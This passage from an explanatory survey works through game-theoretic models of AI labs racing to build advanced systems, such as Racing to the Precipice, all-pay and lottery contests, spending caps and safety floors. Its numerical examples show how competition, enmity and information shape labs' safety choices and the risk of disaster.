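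When the penalty equals the prize, each firm fails 24 percent of the time on average, compared with 33 percent in Game B with d = 1. Each firm expects to gain 0.24, whereas a firm in Game B expects to lose 0.33. A cautious firm does better than in Game B because its rival's mistakes don't harm it and can even benefit it. But each firm could have expected nearly 0.5 if both had taken almost no risk. Competition therefore destroys about half of the prize's value, even though neither firm's failure harms the other.

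So the argument doesn't need the premise that part of the harm falls on others to reach its conclusion about the joint optimum, but shared harm makes the shortfall worse. In Gan's illustrative scenario, with safety spending held at 5 percent of computing power, the chance of disaster would fall from 75 percent to 33 percent if each lab counted the full danger that its own research adds for everyone. If the labs ignored that wider danger but could not improve their odds of winning by speeding up, the chance would fall to 12 percent. Removing both motives would bring it down to 6 percent. The two motives reinforce each other because a lab that counts only a third of the danger will take three times as much danger for the same gain in its odds.

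Which developers can cause a disaster is partly a technical question. Game A is the better model if only the first system past some threshold is powerful enough to do great damage, and Game B is better if a second-placed lab's system is nearly as dangerous. Jensen and colleagues solve their model under both assumptions. They find that if only the winner can cause a disaster, a government that subsidises one of two very different developers does better to help the one that thinks safety is hard to achieve, but that this does not hold in general when every developer can cause one.

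### When skill counts as well as recklessness

Alder and Birch have been equally able so far, so only recklessness could put one ahead of the other. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) lets teams differ in skill as well as recklessness. The report came from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and appeared in *AI & Society* in 2016. Much of the later work on AI races builds on it.

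Each of n teams has a capability c, drawn uniformly from 0 to μ, and chooses a level of safety s from 0 to 1. The team with the highest score, c − s, builds the first AI. That AI works with probability equal to the winner's s and otherwise causes a disaster, so only the winner's safety matters, as in Game A. A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 1 − e if a rival wins safely, and 0 if there is a disaster.

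The teams' enmity is e. At e = 0, a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The parameter μ measures how much skill matters compared with skipping precautions. If μ is 10, a team that drops all its precautions gains an advantage equal to a tenth of the skill gap between the best and worst possible teams. If μ is 0.5, a completely reckless team beats any completely careful one.

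Suppose first that every team knows every capability. Alder is in front, Birch is next, and Δ is the gap between their capabilities. If Alder chooses safety s, Birch can overtake only by choosing a safety level just below s − Δ. It would then get s − Δ, whereas letting Alder win gives it (1 − e)s. Birch is indifferent when

s − Δ = (1 − e)s, so s = Δ / e

If Alder were any safer than this, Birch would overtake. Alder therefore chooses Δ/e, or complete safety if Δ/e is above 1. Armstrong and colleagues give the same formula, and so do Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*. With a lead of 0.3, Alder's AI is 30 percent safe at an enmity of 1, 60 percent safe at 0.5, and completely safe at 0.3 or less. (Alder might be less safe still if Birch bluffed, choosing a level of safety so low that it would regret winning. The formula assumes that it does not.)

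Armstrong and colleagues do not vary how bad a disaster is, but it is easy to add a cost d as in the earlier games. Winning at safety s is then worth s(1 + d) − d, and losing to a team with safety s is worth s(1 − e + d) − d. Birch is indifferent when

(s − Δ)(1 + d) = s(1 − e + d), so s = Δ(1 + d) / e

The leader's safety is this amount or 1, whichever is smaller. If Alder and Birch are exactly level, Δ is zero and so is the winner's safety, however large d is, as in Game A. The harm cancels out completely in Game A only because the two are exactly tied. Even a small lead makes the leader's safety depend on the size of the disaster. If enmity is 1 and Alder leads by only 0.05, Alder is 5 percent safe when d is 0, 50 percent safe when d is 9, and completely safe when d is 19.

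In the formula, d enters only by dividing e by 1 + d, so a worse disaster also has the same effect as lower enmity. The model's most alarming results assume an enmity of 1 and no extra loss from a disaster, which makes a team indifferent between a catastrophe and its rival's success. That may describe some hostile states, but it doesn't fit executives who would survive a rival's success and might not survive the disaster.

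If no team knows any team's capability, including its own, they all choose the same safety level. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning is worth es more to it than losing. It also makes its own AI less safe by ε, which matters only if it wins, and it wins with probability 1/n. The gain and the loss balance when es/μ = 1/n, so s = μ/(en), again with a maximum of 1.

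If each team knows only its own capability x, more capable teams choose more safety. The same kind of balance gives a safety level of s = x/(1 + e(n − 1)), capped at 1, where n is the number of teams and e is the enmity between them. With two teams and an enmity of 1, each team's safety is half its capability.

Armstrong and colleagues plot the risk of disaster for two and five teams at enmities of 1 and 0.5. Their formulas give these values when μ is 1 or 2:

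| Teams | Enmity (e) | Importance of skill (μ) | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 1 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 2 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

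The risk falls as skill matters more and as enmity declines. Going from two teams to five raises the risk in every row of the table, but not for all values outside it. More teams can lower the risk when each team knows only its own capability, because weak teams take the risks and a crowded race is less likely to have a weak winner. At an enmity of 0.5, five teams become safer than two once μ passes about 3.8. The risk is only about 5 percent by then, so this is a weak argument for splitting up teams.

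Surprisingly, the race is safest when teams don't know where they stand. Such a team cannot tell whether cutting corners would make the difference, so it weighs a modest gain in its chances against the danger of winning with an unsafe AI. A leader that knows its closest rival is just behind has to cut corners to stay ahead. Whether public knowledge is worse than private knowledge depends on how often each creates a dangerous winner. Public knowledge does so when the top two teams are close, and the chance of that shrinks in proportion to 1/μ as skill becomes more important. Private knowledge does so only when every team is weak, and the chance of that shrinks much faster, in proportion to 1/μⁿ. At low μ and low enmity the order can reverse, as it does in the third and fourth rows. Later work on information in races has found that revealing capabilities usually reduces the risk, as Jensen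 and colleagues report.

Armstrong and colleagues suggest lowering enmity by building trust, sharing technology and merging projects. Bova and colleagues extend the same model with a contract that has a similar effect, the windfall clause that O'Keefe and colleagues proposed in 2020. Each competitor agrees to give a fixed share of any enormous profits to good causes if it wins. Losing is then less bad, because the winner keeps less and the losers also value some of what the donations pay for. Suppose the winner gives away half, and the teams regard a donation as 20 percent as bad as a disaster, on the scale used for enmity. An enmity of 0.5 then falls to an effective 0.28, and a leader with a lead of 0.2 raises its safety from 40 to 72 percent. The clause weakens the premise that the winner takes most of the prize, but it works only if every competitor signs it and believes that the winner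 will pay.

All the teams in this race choose their safety once, at the same time. As Fudenberg and Koh note, they never have to find out whether a rival has slowed down or decide how to respond. Their capabilities also come from a random draw, so no team can build or hide a lead, even though the lead largely determines how safe the winner can be without losing the race.

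## How leads, information and limits change the race

Firms in a long race gain and lose leads, and a lead changes how hard each side tries. *Dynamic Contests* (Konrad, 2010) treats such a race as a series of smaller contests, or battles. Suppose the first firm to win two battles takes a prize of 100, and each battle is an all-pay auction.

The race is easiest to analyze backwards. If Alder and Birch have won one battle each, the deciding battle is an all-pay auction between equals. On average their combined spending equals the value of the prize, so each expects to gain nothing. If Alder has won a battle and Birch has not, winning the next one would only tie the race, which is worth nothing to Birch. Birch therefore gives up, and Alder takes the prize while spending almost nothing more. Both firms can foresee this, so they fight the first battle as if it were the whole race, spending 100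 on it between them on average.

Economists call this the *discouragement effect*. A laggard stops trying because catching up would only lead to another expensive fight, and the leader can then ease off. The effect is weaker when luck plays a part. If each battle is a lottery contest, being level is worth 25 to each firm. When Birch trails, it competes for a gain of 25 and Alder for a gain of 75. Each firm would spend 25 if they were level, but now Birch spends about 5 and Alder about 14. Birch still wins the battle a quarter of the time.

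If firms try harder by cutting corners, discouragement makes a lopsided race safer than a close one. It also shifts the corner-cutting toward the start of the race, which may be the best time for it if the technology becomes more dangerous as it improves.

### When the laggard gambles

A firm that is behind may be able to gamble instead of trying harder or giving up. In Liu's *Hail Mary Pass* (2023), each firm can quit for good, make steady progress, or use a risky method that may bring a large gain or a setback. Only the firm in front can finish the product. While it stays in the race, the trailing firm always chooses the risky method, even if that method is slower on average, because steady progress would leave it behind a rival that was also advancing steadily. It quits only when the gap becomes too large. Without the risky method, it would quit as soon as it fell behind.

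The leader usually uses the safe method. But if the risky method is somewhat faster on average, the leader also uses it to push out a laggard that is close to quitting. These gambles risk only the firm's own progress, so Liu's model has no disasters. Still, it suggests that the firm taking the most risk will often be one that is behind but still has a chance of winning.

Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, add a disaster that harms both states. Two states are developing a weapon, and each has one of three levels of knowledge about it. In every period, a state can wait, build the most powerful version its knowledge allows, or build a weaker version it understands better. The more powerful version is more likely to win the race but also more likely to cause a disaster. A state at the third level can build without risk. If nobody wins and there is no disaster, each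 state has a fixed chance of moving up a level before the next period. A state's payoff is 0 if it wins, −e if it loses, and −1 if there is a disaster, where e is the states' enmity and is below 1.

Suppose both states are at the second level and both are waiting. They are equally likely to win in the end, so each expects to lose e/2. If one of them builds the weaker version, let p be the probability that this ends the race in either victory or disaster, and let δ be the probability of disaster alone. Building saves the state its expected loss of e/2 with probability p, but costs it 1 with probability δ. It is worthwhile only if

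p · e/2 > δ, or e > 2δ/p

If p is 12.5 percent and δ is 1 percent, both states wait as long as enmity is no higher than 0.16.

A state at the first level needs a stronger reason to build, because it has no version that it understands well. If enmity is moderate, or if crude technology is unlikely to succeed, it waits. If this laggard later catches up, the race becomes more dangerous, because both states will start building. If enmity is high and crude technology has a reasonable chance of winning, the laggard builds at once. Catching up then makes the race safer, because the laggard can build something just as powerful at less risk. A reckless laggard can also make the leader less careful, since the leader may build early to end the race before the laggard causes a disaster.

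Whether a lead makes a race safer depends on how much the laggard fears losing and how capable it is. A laggard with no real chance gives up, as in Konrad's race, while a capable and desperate one takes the larger risk. These results depend partly on how Stafford and colleagues set up the race. In their model, knowledge grows at the same rate whatever the states do, so a leader cannot ease off, and a state that builds crude technology has a chance of winning however far ahead its rival is. When there is more than one equilibrium, they study only the least dangerous, so real races could be more dangerous.

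The model also shows how safety research can backfire. In one example with an enmity of 0.3, states decide whether to build based on the chance that the most powerful version they can build will cause a disaster each time one of them builds it. When that chance is above about 20 percent, neither the leader nor the laggard builds while there is a gap between them. When it is below about 17 percent, both build their most powerful versions at once. An improvement that lowered the chance from 21 to 16 percent would therefore make a disaster more likely overall. Stafford and colleagues call this *risk compensation*. Further improvements reduce the danger, because the states are already building all they can. For the same reason, safety research is more likely to help when enmity is high.

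### How much a small edge is worth

States in this model can see how far their rivals have got. In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong and colleagues found that such knowledge often makes a race more dangerous, but they assumed that the team with the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, keep most of that model, but with two states and an element of luck. A state whose performance (its capability minus its safety) is g higher than its rival's wins with probability

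1 / (1 + exp(−mg))

The number m is the *decisiveness* of the race, or how strongly a small edge in performance determines the winner. With an edge of 0.1, a state wins 52 percent of the time if m is 1, 62 percent if m is 5, 73 percent if m is 10 and 99 percent if m is 50. As m grows without limit, the model becomes the one Armstrong and colleagues solved. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect decisiveness to be low when nobody knows which line of research will work, and high when a new technology refines an old one.

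Two states that know they are equally capable show why decisiveness matters. If both choose safety s, a state that gives up a small amount of safety, ε, raises its chance of winning by mε/4. Winning is worth es more to it than losing. The sacrifice makes its own technology less safe by ε, which matters in the half of cases in which it wins. The gain and the loss balance when mes/4 = 1/2, so

s = 2 / (me)

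with a maximum of 1. At an enmity of 0.9, the states are completely safe if m is 2, 44 percent safe if m is 5 and 22 percent safe if m is 10. Armstrong and colleagues' result, in which two equal teams abandon safety altogether, is the extreme case.

Emery-Xu and colleagues solve the model for the same three cases as Armstrong and colleagues. When neither state knows any capability, both choose a safety level of μ/(2eq), capped at 1. Here μ is still the highest possible capability, and q is the probability that a rival's capability, after adjusting for luck, falls between 0 and μ. More luck lowers q and makes the states safer. Knowing no capabilities is never more dangerous than private knowledge, in which each state knows only its own. Public knowledge of both capabilities can be more dangerous than private knowledge, depending on decisiveness. In the main example, with μ at 1.44 and enmity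 at 0.9, it is more dangerous only when m is above about 6.

When capabilities are public, most of the danger comes from close races. If luck matters more in such a race, cutting corners brings much less reward, so both states become much safer. When capabilities are private, most of the danger comes from weak states that take large risks. As luck matters more, these states win more often, and their behaviour changes slowly because no state knows whether its own race is close.

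Openness may do little harm even when a small edge decides the race. With the values in the main example and no luck, Armstrong and colleagues' formulas give a risk of about 49 percent whether knowledge is public or private. If skill matters more, with μ at 2, the risk is 38 percent with public knowledge and 30 percent with private knowledge. The case for secrecy therefore holds only when a small edge is decisive and skill matters much more than recklessness. AI labs fall somewhere between the private and public cases. Fudenberg and Koh assume that rivals can observe a firm's internal capabilities only after a delay, when the firm deploys them.

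Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate their results with four historical cases. In the missile race of the 1950s, the United States did not know Soviet capabilities and believed it was far behind, so it built quickly. By 1961 it had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. The space race illustrates a close contest in which capabilities were public, and South Africa's hidden nuclear programme illustrates one in which they were private. States that stay within the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty are the example of laggards that know they are far behind. The cases fit the model but are weak evidence for it. For example, states in the treaty also gain access to civilian technology and face retaliation if they cheat, and either could explain their restraint without any discouragement effect.

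### When the loser's safety also counts

Emery-Xu and colleagues also let the loser's conduct affect the danger. Overall safety is now a weighted average, in which the winner's safety has weight γ and the loser's has weight 1 − γ. When capabilities are unknown, each state's safety is the earlier amount multiplied by

γ + (1 − γ)(1 − e)

With μ at 1.44, enmity at 0.9 and no luck, each state is 80 percent safe if only the winner counts. If both count equally, safety falls to 44 percent, and the risk of disaster rises from 20 to 56 percent.

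The reason is a form of moral hazard, in which half of a state's safety effort now protects its rival's victory, an outcome the state hardly values more than a disaster. When capabilities are private or public, the loser is also usually the weaker state, and weaker states tend to be less careful, so giving more weight to the loser's safety raises the risk.

In Game B, by contrast, firms were more careful than in Game A because the loser could also cause a disaster. Losers in Game B had something left to protect. In Emery-Xu and colleagues' main model, a disaster does no harm beyond the loss of the prize, so at high enmity a losing state has little reason to prevent one. If a disaster also did each state as much harm as the prize is worth, both states in the example above would choose complete safety, whether or not the loser's conduct counted.

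### Limits on spending

Governments can try to slow a race by limiting what each side spends, but Che and Gale (1998) showed in *Caps on Political Lobbying* that such a limit can raise total spending. In the all-pay auction where the prize is worth 10 to Alder and 6 to Birch, they spend an average of 4.8 between them without a limit.

Now suppose that neither firm may spend more than 2.8, and that a coin toss settles ties. If Alder spends 2.8, Birch can match it and win half the time, which gives Birch 3 − 2.8 = 0.2 on average, more than it would get by staying out. Alder gets 5 − 2.8 = 2.2 on average by also spending 2.8, and any lower bid would lose. Both firms therefore spend exactly 2.8, and total spending rises to 5.6. The firm that values the prize less now wins half the time instead of 30 percent of the time, and the firms' combined profit falls from 4 to 2.4.

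The cap removes Birch's discouragement. Without it, Birch often stayed out because Alder could outspend it. The effect occurs only within a certain range:

| Cap on each firm's spending | Average total spending |
|---|---|
| 6 or more, or no cap | 4.8 |
| Between 3 and 6 | 4.8 |
| Between 2.4 and 3 | Twice the cap, so between 4.8 and 6 |
| Below 2.4 | Twice the cap, so below 4.8 |

If the firms valued the prize equally, no cap could raise spending. Szech (2015) shows in *Tie-breaks and bid-caps in all-pay auctions* that the result also depends on how ties are settled. Matějka, Onderstal and De Waegenaere (2002) found in *The Effectiveness of Caps on Political Lobbying* that caps raise spending in some cases, but a government that doesn't know how the firms' values compare can still expect a lower cap to reduce spending on average.

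Che and Gale assume that no firm can exceed the cap. In a comment on the paper, Kaplan and Wettstein considered caps that firms can exceed at an extra cost, such as a fine or a less efficient substitute for money. Suppose each unit of effort above 2.8 costs 2 instead of 1. Birch would still pay up to 6 for the prize, but 6 now buys only 4.4 units of effort. The firm that pays more still wins, so each firm's average spending and chance of winning stay the same. Total spending still averages 4.8, but it buys less effort.

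In their reply, Che and Gale (2006) showed that even a soft cap can raise total costs if it affects the stronger firm more. Suppose Alder is better at raising money and Birch relies more on its staff's effort. A limit on money then forces Alder to switch to something it does less well, which narrows the gap between them and intensifies the contest.

A limit on computing power could affect the race in several ways. If labs can replace chips with better algorithms or more engineers, the limit resembles Kaplan and Wettstein's soft cap, and it slows progress without saving the labs any money. If it holds back only the leader, it may encourage rivals that would otherwise give up. Che and Gale warned that limits on research spending could speed up innovation.

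A limit that narrows the leader's advantage can make the leader less careful. In Armstrong and colleagues' model with public capabilities and an enmity of 0.5, a limit on computing power that cut the lead from 0.3 to 0.1 would lower the leader's safety from 60 to 20 percent.

### Limits on recklessness

A government could instead set a safety floor, which is a cap on recklessness. Let r be the highest recklessness that the rules allow in Game B, where the prize is worth 1 and a disaster costs each firm d. If both firms choose r, each expects

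(1 − r)²(1/2 + d) − d

A firm that drops below r loses the prize for certain, so it might as well be perfectly careful, which gives it (1 − r)d − d. Staying at the cap is at least as good when (1 − r)(1/2 + d) ≥ d, or

r ≤ 1 / (1 + 2d)

If a cap on recklessness is no higher than each firm's average recklessness without rules, both firms choose exactly the cap. Average safety therefore rises as the cap is lowered below that average. Looser caps change how the firms randomise but leave their average safety the same. With d = 1, the chance of disaster is 56 percent without rules, 36 percent with a cap of 0.2 and 19 percent with a cap of 0.1. Both firms would support the cap of 0.1, because each would expect to gain 0.22 instead of losing 0.33.

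But the firms in Game B are equal, and spending caps don't backfire between equals either. Suppose instead that the prize is worth 10 to Alder and 6 to Birch, and that each would lose 10 in a disaster. Solved the same way, the game gives an average recklessness of 23 percent for Alder and 18 percent for Birch, and a 37 percent chance of disaster. If a safety floor caps recklessness at 23 percent, both firms choose the maximum. Birch becomes more reckless because it now has an even chance of winning, and the chance of disaster rises to 41 percent. With a cap of 20 percent the chance is 36 percent, and with a cap of 10 percent it is 19 percent. A weak safety floor can therefore backfire as a spending cap can, though only in a narrow range, while a strict one makes disaster less likely.

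A safety floor acts on the danger directly, whereas a limit on computing power leaves firms free to compete by cutting corners on safety, and may give them more reason to do so if it narrows the gap between them. But these games leave out time. If such a limit slows every lab while safety knowledge keeps growing, as in Gan's scenario, it could do more good than a modest safety floor.

Limits on computing power are also easier to enforce than a safety floor. An inspector can count chips but has to infer recklessness from tests and records, and a firm that can pass the tests without being careful is not really bound by the floor.

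## Lottery contests in which firms divide resources between speed and safety

In Games A and B, a firm got ahead only by being reckless. A real lab divides a limited budget of computing power and staff time between making its systems more capable and making them safe. Economists who study this choice have mostly dropped the all-pay auction's rule that the highest effort wins for certain. In their models, more effort raises a firm's chance of winning, as buying more tickets does in a lottery.

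### When effort only buys a chance

The lottery is more realistic, because a lab that outspends its rivals by a tenth can still lose to a better idea. It is also easier to solve. Suppose Alder and Birch compete for a prize of 100, and each firm's chance of winning equals its share of their total spending. If Alder spends x and Birch spends y, Alder expects

100 · x / (x + y) − x

An extra dollar raises Alder's expected winnings by 100y/(x + y)², and Alder should keep spending until this gain falls to 1. If both firms spend the same amount, that happens when each spends 25. Neither firm needs to randomise, because spending 26 against a rival's 25 barely improves the odds instead of guaranteeing a win, as it would in an all-pay auction.

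Together the firms spend 50, half of what equal rivals spend on average in an all-pay auction, and each expects to keep 25. With n equal firms, the same calculation gives total spending of (n − 1)/n of the prize, or 67 for three firms and 90 for ten. Adding firms raises total spending, unlike in an all-pay auction, but rent dissipation is never complete.

Firms' behavior also responds more smoothly to differences between them in a lottery contest than in an all-pay auction. When the prize was worth 10 to Alder and 6 to Birch, Birch stayed out of the all-pay auction 40 percent of the time. In the lottery, Birch always enters. It spends about 1.4, Alder spends about 2.3, and Alder wins 62.5 percent of the time. If the prize becomes worth 20 to Alder, Birch cuts its spending to about 1.1 but Alder raises its own to about 3.6, so total spending rises from 3.75 to 4.6. The same change lowered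 total spending in the all-pay auction from 4.8 to 3.9.

The more decisive a lottery is, the more closely it resembles an all-pay auction. Modellers often raise each firm's effort to a power α before comparing efforts, so that a higher α gives a small edge more weight. Two equal firms competing for a prize of 100 then each spend 25α. Dissipation reaches 100 percent when α is 2, and beyond that the firms have to randomise, as they do in an all-pay auction. Dissipation is therefore low partly because modellers assume a fairly indecisive race, and nobody has measured how decisive the AI race is.

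### An AGI race with no safety choice

The best-known model of an AI race as an "all-pay contest" is the one that Naudé and Dimitri published in 2018, with a journal version in 2020. Every team pays for its research whether or not it wins, but chance decides the winner, so the model is a lottery contest and not an all-pay auction. If team i invests xᵢ and its rival invests xⱼ, team i builds the first AGI with probability

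a · xᵢ / (b + xᵢ + xⱼ)

The number a is the highest chance of success the team's technology allows. The number b measures how hard the research is. Because b adds to the denominator, a team with no rival can still fail, and possibly nobody succeeds. The prize is worth 1, and each unit of effort costs c.

Naudé and Dimitri assume that each team tries to maximise its chance of winning, as long as it does not expect to lose money. A team breaks even when its chance of winning equals its costs, which happens when the two teams' combined effort reaches a/c − b. Naudé and Dimitri call a/c − b the team's competition coefficient.

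Suppose that for Alder a is 0.5, c is 0.05 and b is 2, so its coefficient is 0.5/0.05 − 2 = 8. Birch differs only in having an a of 0.45, so its coefficient is 7. Alder adds effort whenever the combined total is below 8, and Birch cuts back whenever it is above 7. In the only equilibrium, Alder invests 8 and Birch invests nothing. Alder then wins with probability 0.5 × 8/10 = 0.4, but its effort also costs 0.4, so its expected profit is zero. If the two coefficients were equal, any division of the total between the teams would be an equilibrium.

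Whether the weaker team drops out depends on what the teams want. If both maximised expected profit instead, both would enter, with Alder investing about 2.3 and Birch about 1.9. Naudé and Dimitri consider a race in which the stronger team maximises profit and the weaker one still maximises its chance of winning. With the numbers above, Alder would invest only 0.9 and Birch 6.1 under their formulas, making the less capable team six times as likely to win. The conclusion that only the most competitive teams will take part therefore applies to labs that want above all to be first and whose backers will fund them up to the point of breaking even, but not to ordinary firms.

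The model also doesn't include a choice about safety. The optimistic reading is that few teams will compete and the danger will therefore be smaller. The link between fewer teams and less danger comes from Armstrong and colleagues, who found that more teams usually meant more risk. Naudé and Dimitri treat larger investments as a sign of a better and safer AGI, but in their formula investment only makes AGI more likely to arrive.

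This matters for their policy proposals, which include a second prize for useful results short of AGI. Suppose such a result is worth 0.2 to Alder and Alder's best chance of finding it is 0.5. Alder's coefficient rises from 8 to 10, and so does its effort, while the chance that it builds AGI rises from 40 to about 42 percent. Naudé and Dimitri acknowledge that a second prize would make AGI likelier and public control more urgent, but they recommend it anyway because they expect the extra investment to improve quality. A second prize might make more sense if it drew researchers away from AGI, but it can't do so in this model because the same research leads to both results.

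The proposed tax does slow the race. The government would tax the winner at a rate that depends on how unfriendly its AGI is, from zero for a perfectly friendly system to 100 percent for the worst. At 50 percent, Alder's effort falls from 8 to 3 and its chance of success from 40 to 30 percent. At 80 percent, it gives up. But no team in the model can make its AGI friendlier, so the tax only discourages research in general. If teams could choose how friendly to make their AGI, the tax would reward safety, provided that officials could measure friendliness and collect the tax from the winner. As with liability in Game A, they couldn't collect it after the very worst outcomes. The tax also has to cover every serious competitor. If it applied to Alder alone, any rate above 10 percent would push Alder's coefficient below Birch's, and Birch would take over the race.

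### When cheaper computing makes a race safer

Jensen and colleagues put the missing choice into the model. Each lab buys computing power at a price r and divides it between performance and safety. Let Xₚ be the amount a lab uses for performance and Xₛ the amount it uses for safety. Then

performance: p = B · Xₚ^β

safety: s = A · Xₛ^α · p^(−θ)

A and B measure how productive the lab is. The exponents α and β measure how quickly safety and performance improve with more computing power (α here is unrelated to decisiveness). The exponent θ measures the safety tax: a more capable system is harder to make safe if θ is positive and easier if θ is negative.

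A lab's chance of winning, q, is its share of total performance. The number s gives the odds against that lab causing a disaster, so s = 4 means that it avoids one with probability 4/5. Jensen and colleagues combine these individual probabilities in two ways. If every lab can cause a disaster, as in Game B, two labs with s = 4 have a 64 percent chance of a safe outcome, because both have to avoid one. If only the winner can, as in Game A, the chance is 80 percent. Writing σ for the chance of a safe outcome, each lab's payoff when every lab can cause a disaster is

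σq − (1 − σ)d − r(Xₛ + Xₚ)

The lab gets a prize of 1 if it wins and there is no disaster, loses d if there is a disaster, and pays its computing bill in any case. When only the winner can cause a disaster, the lab's expected prize depends on its own chance of being safe, while its expected loss from disaster still depends on the overall chance of disaster.

If computing gets cheaper for two identical labs, both buy more of it and neither gains an advantage. Whether the race becomes safer depends on how s changes when a lab scales up safety and performance together. Doubling the computing used for each multiplies s by 2^(α − θβ). If α and β are both 0.5 and θ is 2, s falls from 4 to 2.8, and the lab's chance of avoiding a disaster falls from 80 to 74 percent. If θ is 0.5, s rises to 4.8 and the chance to 83 percent. Jensen and colleagues find that the same rule holds in equilibrium, where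 cheaper computing lowers safety if θ is greater than α/β and raises it if θ is smaller, whichever labs can cause a disaster.

The effect of a tax on chips therefore depends on whether safety keeps up with capability as labs grow, which is an empirical question. Jensen and colleagues cite one piece of evidence, a 2022 finding by Bai and colleagues that language models trained to be helpful and models trained to be harmless improved at similar rates as they got larger. This is some reason for optimism, but a chatbot that declines harmful requests still falls far short of a system that its makers can reliably control.

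Subsidising computing for only one lab has a less consistent effect. A large enough subsidy makes the race as safe as the government likes, because the other labs can no longer compete and the favoured lab can put its resources into safety. A smaller subsidy can make the race more dangerous if the safety tax is heavy and the money goes to the weaker lab, because the gap narrows and both labs cut corners to stay in contention. Subsidising the more careful lab can also backfire when "careful" means that the lab expects to suffer more from a disaster. Its rival responds by cutting safety further, and the subsidised lab may not be able to make up the difference. Helping the less careful lab can then be safer, because a comfortable lead reduces its temptation to cut corners.

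Jensen and colleagues computed these solutions for many combinations of parameters and do not claim to have proved them. The result for very large subsidies also assumes that the prize is fixed. If a more capable system were worth more even without a rival, the subsidised lab would keep using some of its advantage to go faster.

### Dividing a fixed pool among more firms

Labs may not be able to buy as much computing power and talent as they want at a given price. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues assume instead that the industry has a fixed pool of resources. In that case, splitting the pool among more firms shifts resources from safety to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and the risk of doom once it arrives goes up.

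A small invented game, much cruder than their model, behaves in the same way. In Game C, n firms share a pool of resources equally. Each puts a share z of its resources into speed and the rest into safety. A firm's chance of winning is its share of all the spending on speed, and the winner causes a disaster with probability equal to its own z. The prize is worth 1, and a disaster costs every firm 1. If Alder chooses z and each of the others chooses y, Alder expects

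[z(1 − 2z) − (n − 1)y²] / [z + (n − 1)y]

Setting the derivative to zero and then letting all the firms choose the same share gives z = (n − 1)/(3n − 1).

| Number of firms | Share spent on speed, and chance of disaster | Expected payoff per firm | Payoff to a firm that withdraws |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20% | 0.20 | −0.20 |
| 3 | 25% | 0 | −0.25 |
| 5 | 29% | −0.14 | −0.29 |
| 10 | 31% | −0.24 | −0.31 |

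Cutting safety hurts a firm only if it wins, and a firm with many rivals rarely wins. The gain from extra speed also shrinks as the number of rivals grows, but more slowly, so firms put a growing share of their resources into speed.

Game C has a critical market size like the one Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues found. The race is worth joining with two firms, but with more than three, every firm expects to lose from it. A firm that withdrew would lose even more because, as in Game B, it would still be exposed to its rivals' disasters. (The last column assumes that the other firms carry on as before.) In an article from the university's public policy school, UChicago Harris (2026), Dziuda gives the same explanation for why firms keep going, and the article applies it to AI executives who warn about the technology while spending billions on it. The explanation is plausible, though an executive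 who thinks his own lab is the careful one would behave the same way.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that giving every firm more resources always brings AGI forward, but that the effect on the risk of doom changes sign at the critical market size. Game C can reproduce this if the firms also care about when AGI arrives. Suppose they discount the future at 10 percent a year, and a firm that put everything into speed would reach AGI at a hazard rate of 10 percent a year. If each firm receives ten times the resources, the share that firms spend on speed falls from 24 to 21 percent in a race between two firms, stays at 25 percent with three, and rises from 27 to 28 percent with five.

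Cutting corners makes a firm more likely to end the race now, but on worse terms. If the firm expects to gain from the race, more resources bring those gains closer, so it has more to lose by ending the race badly. If it expects to lose from the race, more resources bring the loss closer, and ending the race badly looks less bad by comparison. Like Jensen and colleagues' model, this one gives a reason to doubt that limits on computing power always help, but here the effect of scarce resources depends on the number of firms, while in theirs it depends on the technology. Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and then giving those that remain enough resources for both safety and capability.

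A firm may also gain by committing to spend less on speed. Suppose two firms, Alder and Birch, play the simple version of Game C, and Alder commits to spending only 10 percent of its resources on speed instead of 20. Birch's best response is to reduce its own share to 15.5 percent, and the chance of disaster falls from 20 to 13 percent. Alder wins less often, but its expected payoff rises from 0.20 to 0.22, while Birch's rises to 0.38. According to UChicago Harris, firms in the full model can gain from such commitments for the same reason.

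The commitment works only if Alder cannot undo it. Once Birch has slowed to 15.5 percent, Alder's best choice would be to go back up to about 18 percent. Birch also gains far more than Alder, so each firm would prefer the other to go first. A rule that binds both firms avoids these problems, and Bueno de Mesquita argues that firms may ask for regulation partly for this reason. He and his co-authors also see a role for a government AI project that puts safety ahead of speed, since private firms might slow down in response to a cautious competitor.

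### The most reckless player sets the standard

The firms in Game C are identical, but real competitors disagree about how much winning matters. *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025) describes a race in which the worried competitors do not accept tighter restrictions than the others.

In Polborn's model, each player decides how powerful to let its technology become. The technology destroys everyone if its power passes a threshold that nobody knows. Polborn compares this with the fear in 1942 that an atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere. The chance of catastrophe depends only on the most powerful version that anyone builds. If there is no catastrophe, the players compete for the prize, and a more powerful version gives its builder a better chance of winning.

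A player whose technology is weaker than the leader's can improve its chance of winning by loosening its own restrictions. This adds nothing to the danger, because the leader's system is already riskier, so the player loosens them until it has caught up. In any equilibrium where players do not randomize, they all end up with the same restrictions, however much some of them fear a catastrophe. The player that values victory most determines how loose those restrictions are, because it has the strongest reason to go beyond the others. Winning over the more cautious players therefore does not make the race safer, and neither does an agreement that leaves out the player that values victory most.

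This conclusion assumes that the only downside of restraint is a loss of power. Polborn notes that if a more powerful system also costs more to build, players that care much less about winning may stay behind.

The size of the risk depends heavily on how decisive the contest is. Polborn uses a lottery with a power α, as described earlier. When α is 3, a player whose technology is 10 percent stronger than its only rival's wins 57 percent of the time. When α is 30, it wins 95 percent of the time. In his numerical example, the chance of catastrophe rises in proportion to the technology's power, and the keenest player thinks a catastrophe ten times as bad as winning is good. His formula gives these risks:

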